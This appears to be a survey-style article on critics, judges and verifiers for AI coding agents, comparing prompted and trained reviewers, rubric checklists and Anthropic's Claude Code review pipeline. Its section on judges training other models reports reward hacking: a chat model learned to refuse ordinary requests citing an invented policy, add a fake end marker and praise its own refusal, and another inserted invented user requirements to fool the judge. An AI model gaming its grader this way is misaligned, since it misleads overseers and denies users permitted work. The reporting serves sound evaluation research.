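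Choosing suitable tasks is a stronger safeguard. Caddie trains on tasks where the agent must keep searching or acting, so the critic can't write out a full solution before the results come in. Its prompted baselines, the same starting model and the much larger Kimi K3, are also among the better ones, and Caddie beat both on the tasks it trained on. Polezhaev and colleagues warn that tool use alone doesn't prevent a critic from dictating the solution. For example, a critic that has read all the relevant files of the web shop has enough information to write the patch.

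Critique-RL is more vulnerable to this behaviour because it trains on self-contained mathematics problems, where Caddie's developers saw it. Xi and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 600 critiques that had turned a wrong answer into a right one, and it rated 93.3% as high quality. A critique that spelled out the correct solution might well have passed that check. GPT-4o also judged that 3.8% of these critiques had given the wrong verdict, so the author sometimes corrected its answer despite the critic's mistake.

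One way to test whether a critic is mostly dictating solutions is to pair it with a model that is better at the task. Before training, CTRL's critic model could solve 7.9% of the CodeContests problems, while GPT-4o solved 20.6% alone and 23.0% with the trained critic's help. A critic that mostly dictated its own solutions would probably have lowered GPT-4o's score. Dictated solutions could still account for some of the gain, since the two models may solve different problems and RL may have improved the critic's own coding.

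## How good can a prompted reviewer get without training?

Trained critics often beat prompted reviewers that were built with little effort. In many papers, the baseline is a single model call that reads the task and the finished work and returns one grade, without using tools or checking its answer. Hu and Chong's prompted verifier worked this way. Without training the model, a developer can do much better by getting more information out of each grade, giving the reviewer a checklist written for the task, or letting it read the surrounding code. Even with these methods, a prompted reviewer is still far from perfect.

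### Getting more out of a grade

When a model grades work from 1 to 5, it assigns a probability to every possible grade, and an ordinary judge reports only the most likely one. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead averages the grades, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a model gives one coding attempt a 90% chance of a 5 and a 10% chance of a 4, and gives another a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4. An ordinary judge grades both 5, but the weighted averages are 4.9 and 4.6, so this method ranks the first attempt higher.

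The full score also averages over separate criteria and repeated passes:

score = (1 / (C × K)) × Σ_c Σ_k Σ_g p(g | task, attempt, criterion c) × value(g)

C is the number of criteria, K is the number of passes for each criterion, and p is the probability of grade g. The main experiments used 20 possible grades, eight passes and three criteria: whether the attempt meets every requirement, whether its output has the expected form, and whether the logs show errors. The model reads two attempts side by side and scores both, and a tournament of these comparisons picks the winner.

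One task, "query-optimize", asks an agent to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. In the successful attempt, the agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two outputs. In the failed one, it gave up on the original query twice, then ran it on a modified copy of the database and compared the new query with that. The reviewing model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, usually noticed the problem but described it as minor. Kwok and colleagues had it compare the two attempts 100 times:

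| Scoring method | Right attempt ahead | Tie | Wrong attempt ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grade from 1 to 5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Expected grade, 1 to 5 | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Expected grade, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

The increase from 12 to 77 correct choices exaggerates the improvement, because the ordinary judge never preferred the wrong attempt and its other verdicts were ties. Breaking those ties at random would have given it about 56 correct choices.

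The same issue affects the paper's wider results, because its accuracy figures count a tie as a miss. Kwok and colleagues couldn't get probabilities from GPT-5.5, so they had it analyse each pair of attempts and passed the analysis to Gemini 2.5 Flash for scoring. With one pass, this method was 80.1% accurate, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own grades. But those grades had tied on 10.9% of the pairs. Random guessing would get about half of the ties right and raise GPT-5.5's accuracy to about 80.4%, so in this test the finer score was no better than guessing at breaking ties.

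Extra passes and extra criteria each raise accuracy by a few percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked 74.7% of pairs correctly with one pass and 77.5% with 16. Accuracy was 75% to 76% with any one of the three criteria and 78.3% with all three.

### How much of the possible gain it recovers

Terminal-Bench 2 tests agents on command-line tasks, and SWE-bench Verified tests them on 500 real software issues. Kwok and colleagues collected five attempts by GPT-5.5 at each Terminal-Bench task and one attempt by each of three models at each SWE-bench issue. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and cheaper model, then chose among the attempts. The last column shows the improvement as a fraction of what a perfect choice would have added.

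| Benchmark | Average attempt | Reviewer's choice | Perfect choice | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |

In absolute terms, the gains are small. Terminal-Bench 2 has 89 tasks, so 3.4 points is about three tasks. On SWE-bench, the best of the three authors, Claude Opus 4.5, scores 76.8% alone, and using the reviewer raises that by 1.4 points, or seven tasks.

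A reviewer can help more when the author is less reliable and makes more attempts. In another Terminal-Bench experiment, with 20 attempts per task, the average attempt succeeded 52.6% of the time, while the attempt the reviewer chose succeeded 67.4% of the time. To choose, the reviewer compared nearly every pair of attempts. A tournament that focused on the early leaders reached 67.1% with 27% fewer comparisons.

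Kwok and colleagues also propose using the score to monitor an agent while it works. On Terminal-Bench, the correlation between step number and score was 0.85 in successful runs and 0.77 in failed ones, so a rising score is weak evidence that a run will succeed.

### Against reward models trained on robot data

In robotics, the same method beat specially trained reviewers. Each test shows two videos of a robot following the same instruction, and the reviewer picks the one where the robot makes more progress. On 500 pairs, Qwen 3.6 35B, a general model, was right 87.4% of the time, compared with 81.4% for RoboReward-8B, a reward model trained on about 45,000 robot episodes, and 78.8% for Robometer-4B, which was trained on about a million comparisons.

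But the general model had the advantage of more than four times as many parameters as RoboReward-8B and eight passes over each pair. With a single pass, it scored 81.5%, almost exactly the same as RoboReward-8B.

Trained reviewers can also use these scoring methods. When Kwok and colleagues applied expected grades and eight passes to RoboReward-8B, its average error against human ratings fell from 1.11 to 0.72. The comparison of 87.4% with 81.4% doesn't include this improved version. It still shows that a large general model can match a small specialist without robot training data, which is useful to a developer who has none. The comparison didn't test how much the same data would improve the large model.

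### A checklist written after reading the code

Finer scoring can't tell a reviewer what a correct fix should include. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* has an agent work that out first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads the bug report, explores the repository and writes about 20 yes-or-no criteria, each with a weight from 1 to 3. The criteria cover the size of the edit, the requirements in the report, the behaviour of the code when it runs, and cheating, such as weakening a test. GPT-5 then checks each patch against the list without running any code:

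score = weight of the criteria met / weight of all criteria

For the web shop, the list might require that the product page works (3), that the shopping basket works (3), that existing tests remain intact (2) and that the patch changes no unrelated files (1). A patch that omits the basket but meets the other requirements would score 6/9, or 0.67. With the list, the reviewer doesn't have to remember the basket while reading a patch that doesn't mention it.

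The researchers had two open models make 16 attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task and compared ways of choosing one attempt. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Method of choosing | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 22.6 | 39.6 |
| Tests written by Sonnet 4.5 | 33.6 | 49.0 |
| Similarity to Sonnet 4.5's own patch | 35.0 | 49.6 |
| GPT-5 grades the patch directly | 37.1 | 50.2 |
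| Checklist | 40.6 | 54.2 |
| Perfect choice | 51.4 | 65.6 |

The checklist recovers 63% and 56% of the possible gain, compared with 50% and 41% for direct grading. These shares are higher than those of Kwok and colleagues, but the models whose work was reviewed here were much weaker, and their mistakes were probably easier to spot.

Much of the benefit comes from reading the repository. When Sonnet 4.5 wrote the checklist from the bug report alone, results fell by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B, to slightly below direct grading, and by 1.4 points for Qwen3-Coder. A checklist written with the code names the class and the file, while one written without it might refer to the file that the patch should change only as the one that generates the HTML.

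The quality of the checklist also matters more than the model that applies it. On Qwen3-Coder's patches, checklists from the best frontier models led to about 54% of tasks solved, compared with about 43% for checklists from Qwen3-32B. Changing the grader from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5 at high reasoning effort raised the result only from 52.6% to 55.0%, roughly within the margin of error. A developer can therefore use a strong model once to read the repository and write the checklist, and a cheap one to grade every patch. Writing the checklist and grading 16 patches cost an average of $0.29 per task, compared with $0.52 for writing and running tests.

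The checklists can be too specific. The researchers took patches that passed the official tests but scored below 0.7 and had GPT-5 classify the criteria those patches failed. It classified 54% of the criteria as useful, often because they pointed to a missed root cause or an untested edge case, and the other 46% as faulty, with problems such as being redundant or requiring one particular fix. Even human-written fixes lost points when they changed a different part of the code from the one the checklist specified.

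Training can improve this step too. After the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 2,000 of Sonnet 4.5's checklist-writing sessions, it selected better patches than both the untrained model and a version trained to judge patches with a yes or no. Part of the improvement came from producing usable checklists more often, since the untrained model did so for only about three-quarters of the tasks.

### Letting a search rewrite the reviewer

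*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović et al., 2026) automates the design of the reviewer. One agent repeatedly edits the code and prompts of other agents, and a search keeps building on the versions that perform best. The underlying model's weights never change. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the researchers used GPT-6 Astra to evolve a coder and a code reviewer together.

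The first reviewer was the usual weak baseline, a single model call that read the task and the patch and returned "accept" or "reject". A new version replaced the current one when it scored higher on a separate set of patches with known outcomes. Later versions read the repository before deciding. One wrote an acceptance checklist from the task description before it saw the patch, then inspected the source code in up to three rounds. The final version applied the patch to a scratch copy of the repository.

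Iacob and colleagues compared the final reviewer with its predecessors on the same 337 patches. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good patches accepted and the share of bad patches rejected, so guessing scores 50%.

| Reviewer | Failing patches accepted | Passing patches accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier versions | 85% | 89% | 52% |
| Final version | 19% | 47% | 64% |

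The earlier versions of the reviewer were barely better than guessing. The final version catches most bad patches, but it also rejects more than half of the good ones. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the 95% interval for the drop in accepted failing patches runs from 12 to 80 points.

The final reviewer looks worse on the full set of 1,181 patches that it judged during the search. It accepted 35% of the passing patches and 21% of the failing ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 57%. Three-quarters of the patches passed their tests, so about 70% of its rejections were of passing patches. The selection rule may have contributed to the high rejection rate, because it also rewarded a new reviewer for rejecting patches that its predecessor had accepted.

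The coder that evolved alongside the reviewers solved 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a coder from a search without them. The gain is more likely to have come from shared code than from accurate reviews, because the reviewers were still accepting more than 80% of failing patches when the search produced its best coder. Of the accepted code edits, 83% changed parts that the coder and reviewer shared, so work on one could also improve the other.

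Like training, a search of this kind needs patches with known outcomes and a lot of compute. The whole run used the equivalent of 2.9 billion input tokens, mostly for testing agents.

### How Anthropic reviews Claude Code

Anthropic combines several of these methods in the review process for Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code's own code. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, describes the path of a typical change:

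1. Claude runs the tests and the build, and a second agent reviews the change in a fresh conversation.
2. Once the author proposes the change for merging, several agents look for bugs in parallel. Other agents vote on each finding, and the system ranks the ones that survive by severity.
3. A separate review looks for security problems. Unresolved findings from either review block the change.
4. A classifier estimates the risk and requires approval from zero, one or two people. Some parts of the code always require a person.
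5. The tests run again on the latest version of the code, and Anthropic's employees use the change before customers do.

The team also gives its agents ways to gather evidence. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, recommends three kinds of test. End-to-end tests run the whole program as a user would, property tests check that a rule holds for many inputs, and differential tests compare the outputs of two versions. A reviewer can often settle a question by running these tests instead of arguing about it.

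From June to September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share that the team later had to undo fell by more than 40%. The figures suggest that the process can handle a large volume of code, but they don't isolate the effect of the AI review, because the tests, the gradual release and the model writing the code also affect how often the team has to undo a change. The figures also leave out bugs that never lead the team to undo a change.

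Anthropic sells a similar reviewer, though its findings don't block changes. According to Anthropic's *Code Review*, each agent looks for a different class of problem, and a later step checks the findings against the code's actual behaviour. Customers can add a file of instructions to every agent's prompt, for example to limit the number of minor comments or to require any claim about behaviour to cite a line of source code.

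In Anthropic's own use, the reviewer commented on 84% of changes over 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 findings, and on 31% of changes under 50 lines. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect. This probably understates the false alarm rate, because engineers may ignore a false alarm without marking it.

False alarms also have different consequences when agents act on reviews. Osmani (2026), in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*, describes an agent that picks up a reviewer's finding and updates the code change before the author gets back. If the finding is wrong and the agent doesn't check it, the agent makes an unnecessary edit.

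### What more passes can't fix

Repeating a review averages out random errors but leaves systematic ones in place. For the average of K independent passes,

expected squared error = bias² + variance / K

If a reviewer notices a bug in 30% of its passes, five independent passes will catch it at least once 83% of the time (1 − 0.7^5). But even fifty passes will miss a crash in the shopping basket if the reviewer never checks there. Kwok and colleagues found that the benefit of extra passes tailed off because the model kept making the same mistakes on harder examples.

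A different model may catch bugs that the first one misses. The developer paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, objects that every reviewer in Anthropic's process is Claude. In his own logs, he found 51 cases where a model from another company had reviewed a change after Claude had. In 29 of them, the second review found at least one serious bug. One bug counted a refund twice after a payment timed out. About a quarter of the other models' findings were wrong, by Claude's assessment.

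paddo calls the result "a signal, not a benchmark". The most important gap is that he didn't run a second Claude review on the same changes, so any further pass might have found some of the bugs. The 51 reviews also covered few independent cases. The serious bugs came from about ten changes, one of which accounted for 12 of the 29 reviews, and some of the code had changed since Claude reviewed it.

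Iacob and colleagues measured a shared bias more directly, in reviewers of scientific papers. One evolved reviewer accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. The team corrected the bias by rewarding new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that earlier reviewers had accepted. The resulting reviewer treated the two groups about equally, but accuracy on human-written papers fell from 84% to 80%.

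Repetition also can't make up for missing context. On query-optimize, Gemini 2.5 Flash had only the records of the two attempts, and even with all the scoring improvements it rated the wrong one higher 23% of the time. Access to the repository improved GPT-5's code reviews, and a reviewer with access to the database could have run both queries and compared the results.

Prompted reviewers can also be expensive. Choosing among five attempts can take 240 calls per task, because five attempts make ten pairs and each pair is judged eight times on each of three criteria. That may be acceptable with a cheap model. Anthropic's product takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 per review, and customers who request a review after every update pay that each time.

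Repeated reviews can also go on too long. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one change to Claude Code went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. At the product's average price, fifty reviews would cost $750 to $1,250. According to paddo, the team's reviewer now stops after three rounds and prompts the author to rethink the change.

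## Do judges trained to reason beat prompted reasoning models?

Extra passes add to the cost of every run of a prompted reviewer. Training a smaller model to reason well before it gives a verdict could move some of that cost to the start. In 2025, several groups trained judges this way to choose the better of two answers. The judges beat the models they were trained from, but lost to large prompted reasoning models from the same period on most tests. They came closest on tests with the kind of fault they had been trained to find.

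### From a pair of answers to a reward

Training a judge with RL requires a score for each judgment, but most chatbot requests have no answer key. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, solves this by building pairs of answers in which the better one is known in advance. For 17,000 real chatbot requests, a model produced the worse answer by altering the request and answering the altered version, which gave a fluent answer to the wrong question. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse answer had the wrong result. The judge reads the request and both answers, reasons, and picks one. It earns 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one, and GRPO makes the reasoning that led to right choices more likely.

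An example in *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how a judge reaches its choice. A user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. Answer A is a bare list of eleven symptoms. Answer B, labelled the better one, explains the disease, describes seven symptoms and recommends seeing a healthcare provider. The judge classifies the request as chat and writes its own criteria: accuracy 40%, comprehensiveness 30%, clarity 20% and helpfulness 10%. It writes that some of A's symptoms, such as vision loss, are not typical of the disease, and chooses B. In training, that choice would earn a reward of +1. Another version of the judge praises A's clear layout and chooses A, which would earn −1.

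The winning argument is partly doubtful, because sickle cells can block small blood vessels in the eye and vision problems are a recognised complication of the disease. The judge would still earn the full +1, because the reward depends only on its choice.

### Swapping the order

Judges often favour an answer because of its position. Whitehouse and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on JudgeBench, a set of 350 hard pairs of answers about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. The model chose correctly 67% of the time with the answers in one order and 42% with them swapped.

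J1 therefore trains on every pair in both orders. One version rewards the judge only if it picks the better answer both times, so a judge that always chooses the first answer gets no reward. Another version avoids the effect of order by having the judge score each answer separately, and rewards it if the better answer gets the higher score.

The table compares these versions on PPE Correctness, which has 12,700 pairs with known right answers. All the judges started from Llama-3.1-8B. The last column averages the results from the two answer orders. For judges that score answers separately, it counts ties as half right.

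| Judge | Right in both orders | Flips or ties | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, compares answers | 30.2% | 44.1% | 54.4% |
| Trained on both orders | 39.1% | 36.8% | 58.8% |
| Trained with the consistency reward | 43.9% | 28.7% | 58.3% |
| Prompted, scores separately | 42.9% | 25.1% | 55.5% |
| Trained, scores separately | 53.8% | 9.4% | 58.5% |

The consistency reward made the judge more consistent but no more accurate. All three trained judges have an average accuracy of 58% to 59%, and differ mainly in how often they leave a pair undecided. Asking the untrained model to score each answer separately left fewer pairs undecided than training with the consistency reward did. If a prompted judge is unreliable, separate scoring is worth trying before training a judge.

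### Five judges and their successors

J1 and RM-R1 both use RL with a right-or-wrong reward. Before RL, RM-R1 learns to imitate about 8,700 examples of reasoning from stronger models such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whereas *JudgeLRM* (2025) uses RL alone. JudgeLRM improved most over ordinary fine-tuning in subjects where a larger share of the questions require reasoning.

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepSeek-GRM, which writes a set of principles for each request, critiques the answers against them and scores each answer from 1 to 10. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FARE, a model built at Salesforce and trained without RL. FARE judges each training example four times, and the developers fine-tune it on one of its own correct judgments.

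The scores below are percentages for the largest version of each judge where the source gives one. RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning, and RM-Bench tests whether a judge notices small errors and ignores differences in style.

| Judge | Starting model | Training data | Reward | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1 | Llama, 8B and 70B | 22,000 artificial pairs | 1 if right | 93.3 | 82.7 |
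| RM-R1 | Qwen2.5, 7B to 32B | Public preference pairs | +1 if right, −1 if wrong | 91.4 | 79.1 |
| JudgeLRM | Qwen2.5, 3B and 7B | JudgeLM training set | RL only | 75.2 | 64.7 |
| DeepSeek-GRM | Gemma-2-27B | 237,000 preference pairs in the RL stage | +1 if the best answer scores highest, otherwise −1 | 86.0 | – |
| FARE | Qwen3-8B-Base and gpt-oss-20B | 2.5 million examples of five judging tasks | None (SFT) | – | 90.5 |

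Prompting a model to write its own principles does not always make it a more accurate judge. On difficult chat comparisons, it raised Gemma-2-27B's accuracy from 59.1% to 64.0% but barely changed GPT-4o's, which went from 76.1% to 75.9%. Better principles raised accuracy to 68.0% for Gemma and 77.8% for GPT-4o, but these figures are optimistic because the researchers had kept only principles that led GPT-4o to the correct scores.

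The principles mattered more in the trained judge, DeepSeek-GRM, which averaged 69.9 over several benchmarks with them and 67.5 without them. But prompted GPT-4o scored higher, at 71.3. DeepSeek-GRM beat it only when a second trained model discarded the worse half of DeepSeek-GRM's judgments, which raised the average to 72.0 with eight judgments per question and 72.8 with 32.

Judges from 2026 emphasize sound reasons more. According to Li and colleagues, RM-NLHF and R-Align reward a judge for reasons that agree with reference critiques or rationales, while Rubric-ARM trains a separate model to write the criteria. Their *EnGRICH* rewards a judge for covering key points from human critiques. On RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, it raised Qwen3-4B's score from 52.3% to 65.4%, while RL that rewarded only the judge's choice reached 62.3%. The 14-billion-parameter version of RM-R1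 scored about the same as *EnGRICH*, at 65.3%, and the best judge in their comparison, UniRRM-14B, scored 72.7%. Li and colleagues tested no prompted frontier model, so these figures show progress among trained judges but not whether they beat prompted ones.

### Trained judges beside prompted models

The next table compares two trained judges with their starting models and with prompted reasoning models from about the same time. The first four rows come from Whitehouse and colleagues and the rest from the FARE study. JudgeBench counts a pair as correct only if the judge is right in both orders, so random guessing scores 25%.

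| Model | JudgeBench | RM-Bench | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | 48.6 | 69.5 | 65.7 |
| The same model after general reasoning training | 46.0 | 80.8 | 71.1 |
| The same model after judge training (J1) | 60.0 | 82.7 | 72.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 68.9 | 88.6 | 76.5 |
| gpt-oss-20B, prompted | 59.4 | 89.9 | 71.7 |
| The same model after judge training (FARE) | 64.3 | 90.5 | 74.4 |
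| gpt-oss-120B, prompted | 70.3 | 92.0 | 77.8 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 84.9 | 93.8 | 87.0 |

Both judges outscored their starting models in all three tests but fell short of the strongest prompted model in each. GPT-5 beat FARE by 20 points on JudgeBench. Even gpt-oss-120B, a larger model from the same family as FARE's starting model, beat FARE without any judge training. FARE is much cheaper to run, with only 3.6 billion of its 20 billion parameters active at a time.

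Whitehouse and colleagues argue that J1 does better than DeepSeek-R1 where answers can't be checked objectively. Their best evidence is RewardBench, where J1 leads 93.3% to 90.6%. But they used RewardBench to decide which version of J1 to keep, which gives J1 an advantage there. On 10,200 human preferences between chatbot answers, DeepSeek-R1 leads 68.0% to 66.3%.

Large models probably do so well on JudgeBench because choosing the right answer often requires solving the problem. RM-R1's prompt tells the judge to solve any reasoning question before comparing the answers, and J1 learned to write reference answers during training. FARE avoids reference answers because a wrong one can ruin the judgment. That may be sensible for a small judge, but the risk is lower for a model that can reliably solve the problem.

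Tools can make up for part of a small judge's disadvantage. In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained TIR-Judge, an 8-billion-parameter judge, to write and run Python while judging, so it can check a calculation or count the words in an answer instead of estimating. During training, a correct choice earns a reward of 1 if the output has the required form and the code runs without errors in at most three calls, and 0.1 otherwise. When choosing from a list of answers on RewardBench 2, TIR-Judge reached 96% of the score of Claude Opus 4, a frontier model from earlier that year.

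### Judge training, reasoning training and longer thinking

The Llama rows in the table show the effects of judge training and general reasoning training separately. The second model learned from 800,000 examples of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, without a particular focus on judging. It achieved most of J1's improvement on RM-Bench and PPE Correctness. On JudgeBench, general reasoning training didn't help at all, while judge training added 11 points. Some of those points may reflect more consistent answers rather than better judgment, since J1 trained on both orderings of each response pair and JudgeBench requires a right answer in both.

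*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares judge training and thinking more cleanly. It uses one model, Qwen3-8B, which can answer directly or think first, and measures how often the model's choice matched that of a larger judge, gpt-oss-120b.

| Qwen3-8B | Answers directly | Thinks first |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 79.8% | 85.0% |
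| Trained to judge | 90.0% | 94.8% |

Judge training added about ten points and thinking added about five, whether or not the other was used. The training effect is probably larger here than it would be elsewhere, because gpt-oss-120b produced the labels for both training and testing. The judge could improve by learning patterns specific to that model's labels.

RM-R1's experiments support the same division. On RewardBench, Qwen2.5-32B scored 85.8% with prompting and 89.5% after RL alone. Adding instructions to write criteria and classify the task raised the score to 90.8%, and training the model to copy stronger models' reasoning before RL raised it to 91.4%. Chen and colleagues conclude that RL alone is insufficient, but it accounts for about two-thirds of the 5.6-point gain.

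A version of the same model fine-tuned to output only the verdict scored 90.9% on RewardBench, almost as high as the full method. On RMB, another set of comparisons, it scored 65.9%, compared with 73.0% for the full method. Reasoning therefore seems to help much more on RMB than on RewardBench.

Longer reasoning also helped. Liu and colleagues trained three judges on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning at low, medium and high effort. The judges used an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens per judgment, and their agreement scores with gpt-oss-120b were 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3, where 100 is perfect agreement. Going from medium to high effort took nearly five times as many tokens and added 3.3 points.

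### When a judge trains another model

A judge that does well on a fixed test may fail when another model is trained over thousands of attempts to raise the judge's scores. Liu and colleagues tested this, using gpt-oss-120b's scores of answers, from 0 to 9, as a stand-in for the truth. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to predict those scores, some directly and others after reasoning. Each judge then supplied the reward for training three chat models, and gpt-oss-120b graded the results.

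The chat models soon learned to exploit judges that answered directly. Most of these models eventually got a perfect 9 from the judge that trained them, while their grades from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges only delayed this. When the chat models were trained with reasoning judges, their grades from gpt-oss-120b kept rising, slowly at first and then sharply after 700 to 1,000 training steps.

Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 answers from the Llama-3.1-8B model and found that it had learned to use the same strategy in all of them. For example, when asked for at least 350 words on habits to change to become successful, the model refused and wrote that the platform's policy forbade writing text. It then added a false marker for the end of the response, a note praising the refusal as correct, and an invented policy that banned exactly this kind of request.

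The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard-V2 uses GPT-4.1 to compare a model's answers with those of a baseline model. On creative writing, the small Llama model scored 89.6%, behind o3 at 92.4% and well ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 72.5%. A second Llama model, trained with a judge that compares pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%. This second model added to the user's request invented requirements that its own answer met and the baseline's might not. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own.

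The prompt for gpt-oss-120b already included rules against such manipulation. Liu and colleagues added more rules aimed at this trick, and the judge still failed to detect it. The two chat models built on Qwen did worse on Arena-Hard, so the result may depend partly on the model being trained.

The rising grades are therefore a warning sign. One plausible explanation is that the reasoning judges had copied gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and shared its blind spots, so a trick that fooled them also fooled gpt-oss-120b. When the judges were trained with RL alone, without the copying stage, the chat models fooled only the judge used to train them.

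These differences barely showed up in ordinary accuracy tests. The 4-billion-parameter judge had an agreement score of 85.9 with copying and 85.1 without it. A 14-billion-parameter judge that answered directly using a rubric scored 89.7, slightly above the best reasoning judge, but chat models still exploited it. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports that models can also raise their rubric scores by exploiting incomplete criteria.

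Prompting alone did not solve the problem either. Chat models that trained with an unmodified Qwen3 reasoning judge improved very little.

Li and colleagues had a better result with *EnGRICH*, though over a much shorter run. They used it to train a chat model for 100 steps and tested the model on IFEval, where a program checks whether answers follow instructions. The score rose from 84.8% to 87.1%. When they trained the model with a judge that had been rewarded only for its choices, the IFEval score instead fell to 83.7%, although an AI judge scored the model's creative writing higher than before. The trick that Liu and colleagues found took hundreds of steps to develop, so 100 steps may be too few for a similar one to appear.

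A judge is harder to exploit when it has a correct answer to compare with. In the FARE study, the judge compared a model's answers with known solutions during RL on reasoning problems. The trained model averaged 45.2% on six benchmarks, 14% higher than a model trained with a text-matching program. The judge could recognise correct answers written in an unexpected form. The benchmarks also had known answers, so inventing a policy would not have raised the model's score.

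### Choosing an answer and finding a fault

Reviewing is easier in pairwise tests than in an agent pipeline. Suppose a judge is given two patches for the web shop, one that fixes only the product page and one that also fixes the shopping basket. The extra lines in the second patch show what the first one omits. A reviewer given only the incomplete patch has no second patch to compare it with, and isn't told whether it has a fault.

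A pairwise judge also doesn't have to decide whether an answer is good enough. J1's scoring version earns the same reward for scores of 9 and 8 as for scores of 3 and 2, as long as the better answer gets the higher score. Such a judge can be useful for best-of-N selection, but its training doesn't teach it when to accept a patch and when to send it back.

ProcessBench is closer to real review. The judge reads one solution to a mathematics problem and must identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. The score combines accuracy on flawed and correct solutions. FARE raised gpt-oss-20B's score from 73.9 to 84.4, about the same as GPT-5's 84.6. This gain was twice its gain on JudgeBench. FARE's training data included many solutions with labels for individual steps, so training on finding errors seems to have helped more than training on choosing answers, but the study did not train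 separate judges on each to test this.

Tool calls show a similar pattern. FARE was trained to recognise planted errors, such as extra arguments added to correct calls. This training raised gpt-oss-20B's score on When2Call, a pairwise test of tool use, from 61.3% to 76.7%, just above GPT-5's 75.8%. The 32-billion-parameter RM-R1, which was trained on chat, mathematics and code, scored 23.9%, slightly below chance.

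In another test, judges choose the better of two test cases for a program, a skill that matters when a reviewer has to expose a bug by running code. When shown each pair in both orders, prompted gpt-oss-120B chose correctly both times for only 32% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. FARE's general training improved gpt-oss-20B by 12 points on this test, and training on another 15,000 pairs of coding answers added 10 more.

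In all three tests, the judge receives the material it has to examine, whereas a code reviewer must also decide where to look.

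## Do trained verifiers pick out successful coding runs?

A verifier for coding agents can read the full record of a run, including every file the agent opened and every test it ran. Training labels are easy to get, because running hidden tests afterwards shows whether the agent succeeded. Verifiers trained on these labels choose better than chance among an agent's attempts, and often achieve between a quarter and a half of the gain from perfect selection. There is much less evidence that they choose better than a strong prompted model.

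### Learning from hidden tests

*Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the method that most later work follows. The researchers collected 2,438 real issues from 11 Python projects, each with a working copy of the software and a set of tests. They had agents attempt the issues and labelled each trajectory by whether its patch passed the tests. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on 1,318 successful and 1,318 failed trajectories to read a trajectory and answer YES or NO to whether the agent had solved the issue.

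The score comes from the probabilities of the two answers:

score = p(YES) / (p(YES) + p(NO))

If the model gives YES a probability of 0.6 and NO a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75. A developer can use this score to choose among attempts or as a reward in RL.

On SWE-bench Verified, the agent solved 20.6% of issues in one attempt. It solved 29.8% when the verifier chose among 8 attempts and 32.0% with 16 attempts. A perfect choice among 16 would have reached 42.8%, so the verifier achieved about half of the possible gain.

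The verifier's usefulness depended on whose runs it was trained on. Some came from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the rest from the fine-tuned Qwen agent that the verifier would later judge. When a verifier trained on both kinds chose among eight attempts, the agent's success rate reached about 27%. With a verifier trained only on the GPT and Claude runs, the rate levelled off at around 22%, barely above that of a single attempt. The GPT and Claude training set was also smaller, with 443 successful runs against 875, but the result suggests that a verifier partly learns what a particular agent's failures look like.

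### Adding tests to the score

Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *R2E-Gym*, compared a verifier that runs code with one that only reads. The reading verifier was a 14-billion-parameter model trained by the same recipe. For the verifier that runs code, they trained a model to explore the repository and write ten tests for each issue. They excluded patches that broke more of the project's existing tests than other patches did, then ranked the rest by how many of the ten new tests they passed. Their agent made 26 attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Verified.

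| Method of choosing | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| Single attempt | 34.4% |
| Reading verifier | 42.8% |
| Generated tests | 43.7% |
| Both | 51.0% |
| Perfect choice | 64.4% |

The combination works because the two methods make different mistakes. Generated tests produce many ties because, for most issues, fewer than 20% of them separated the top-ranked correct patches from the incorrect ones. On a few issues, up to 10% of the tests passed incorrect patches and failed correct ones.

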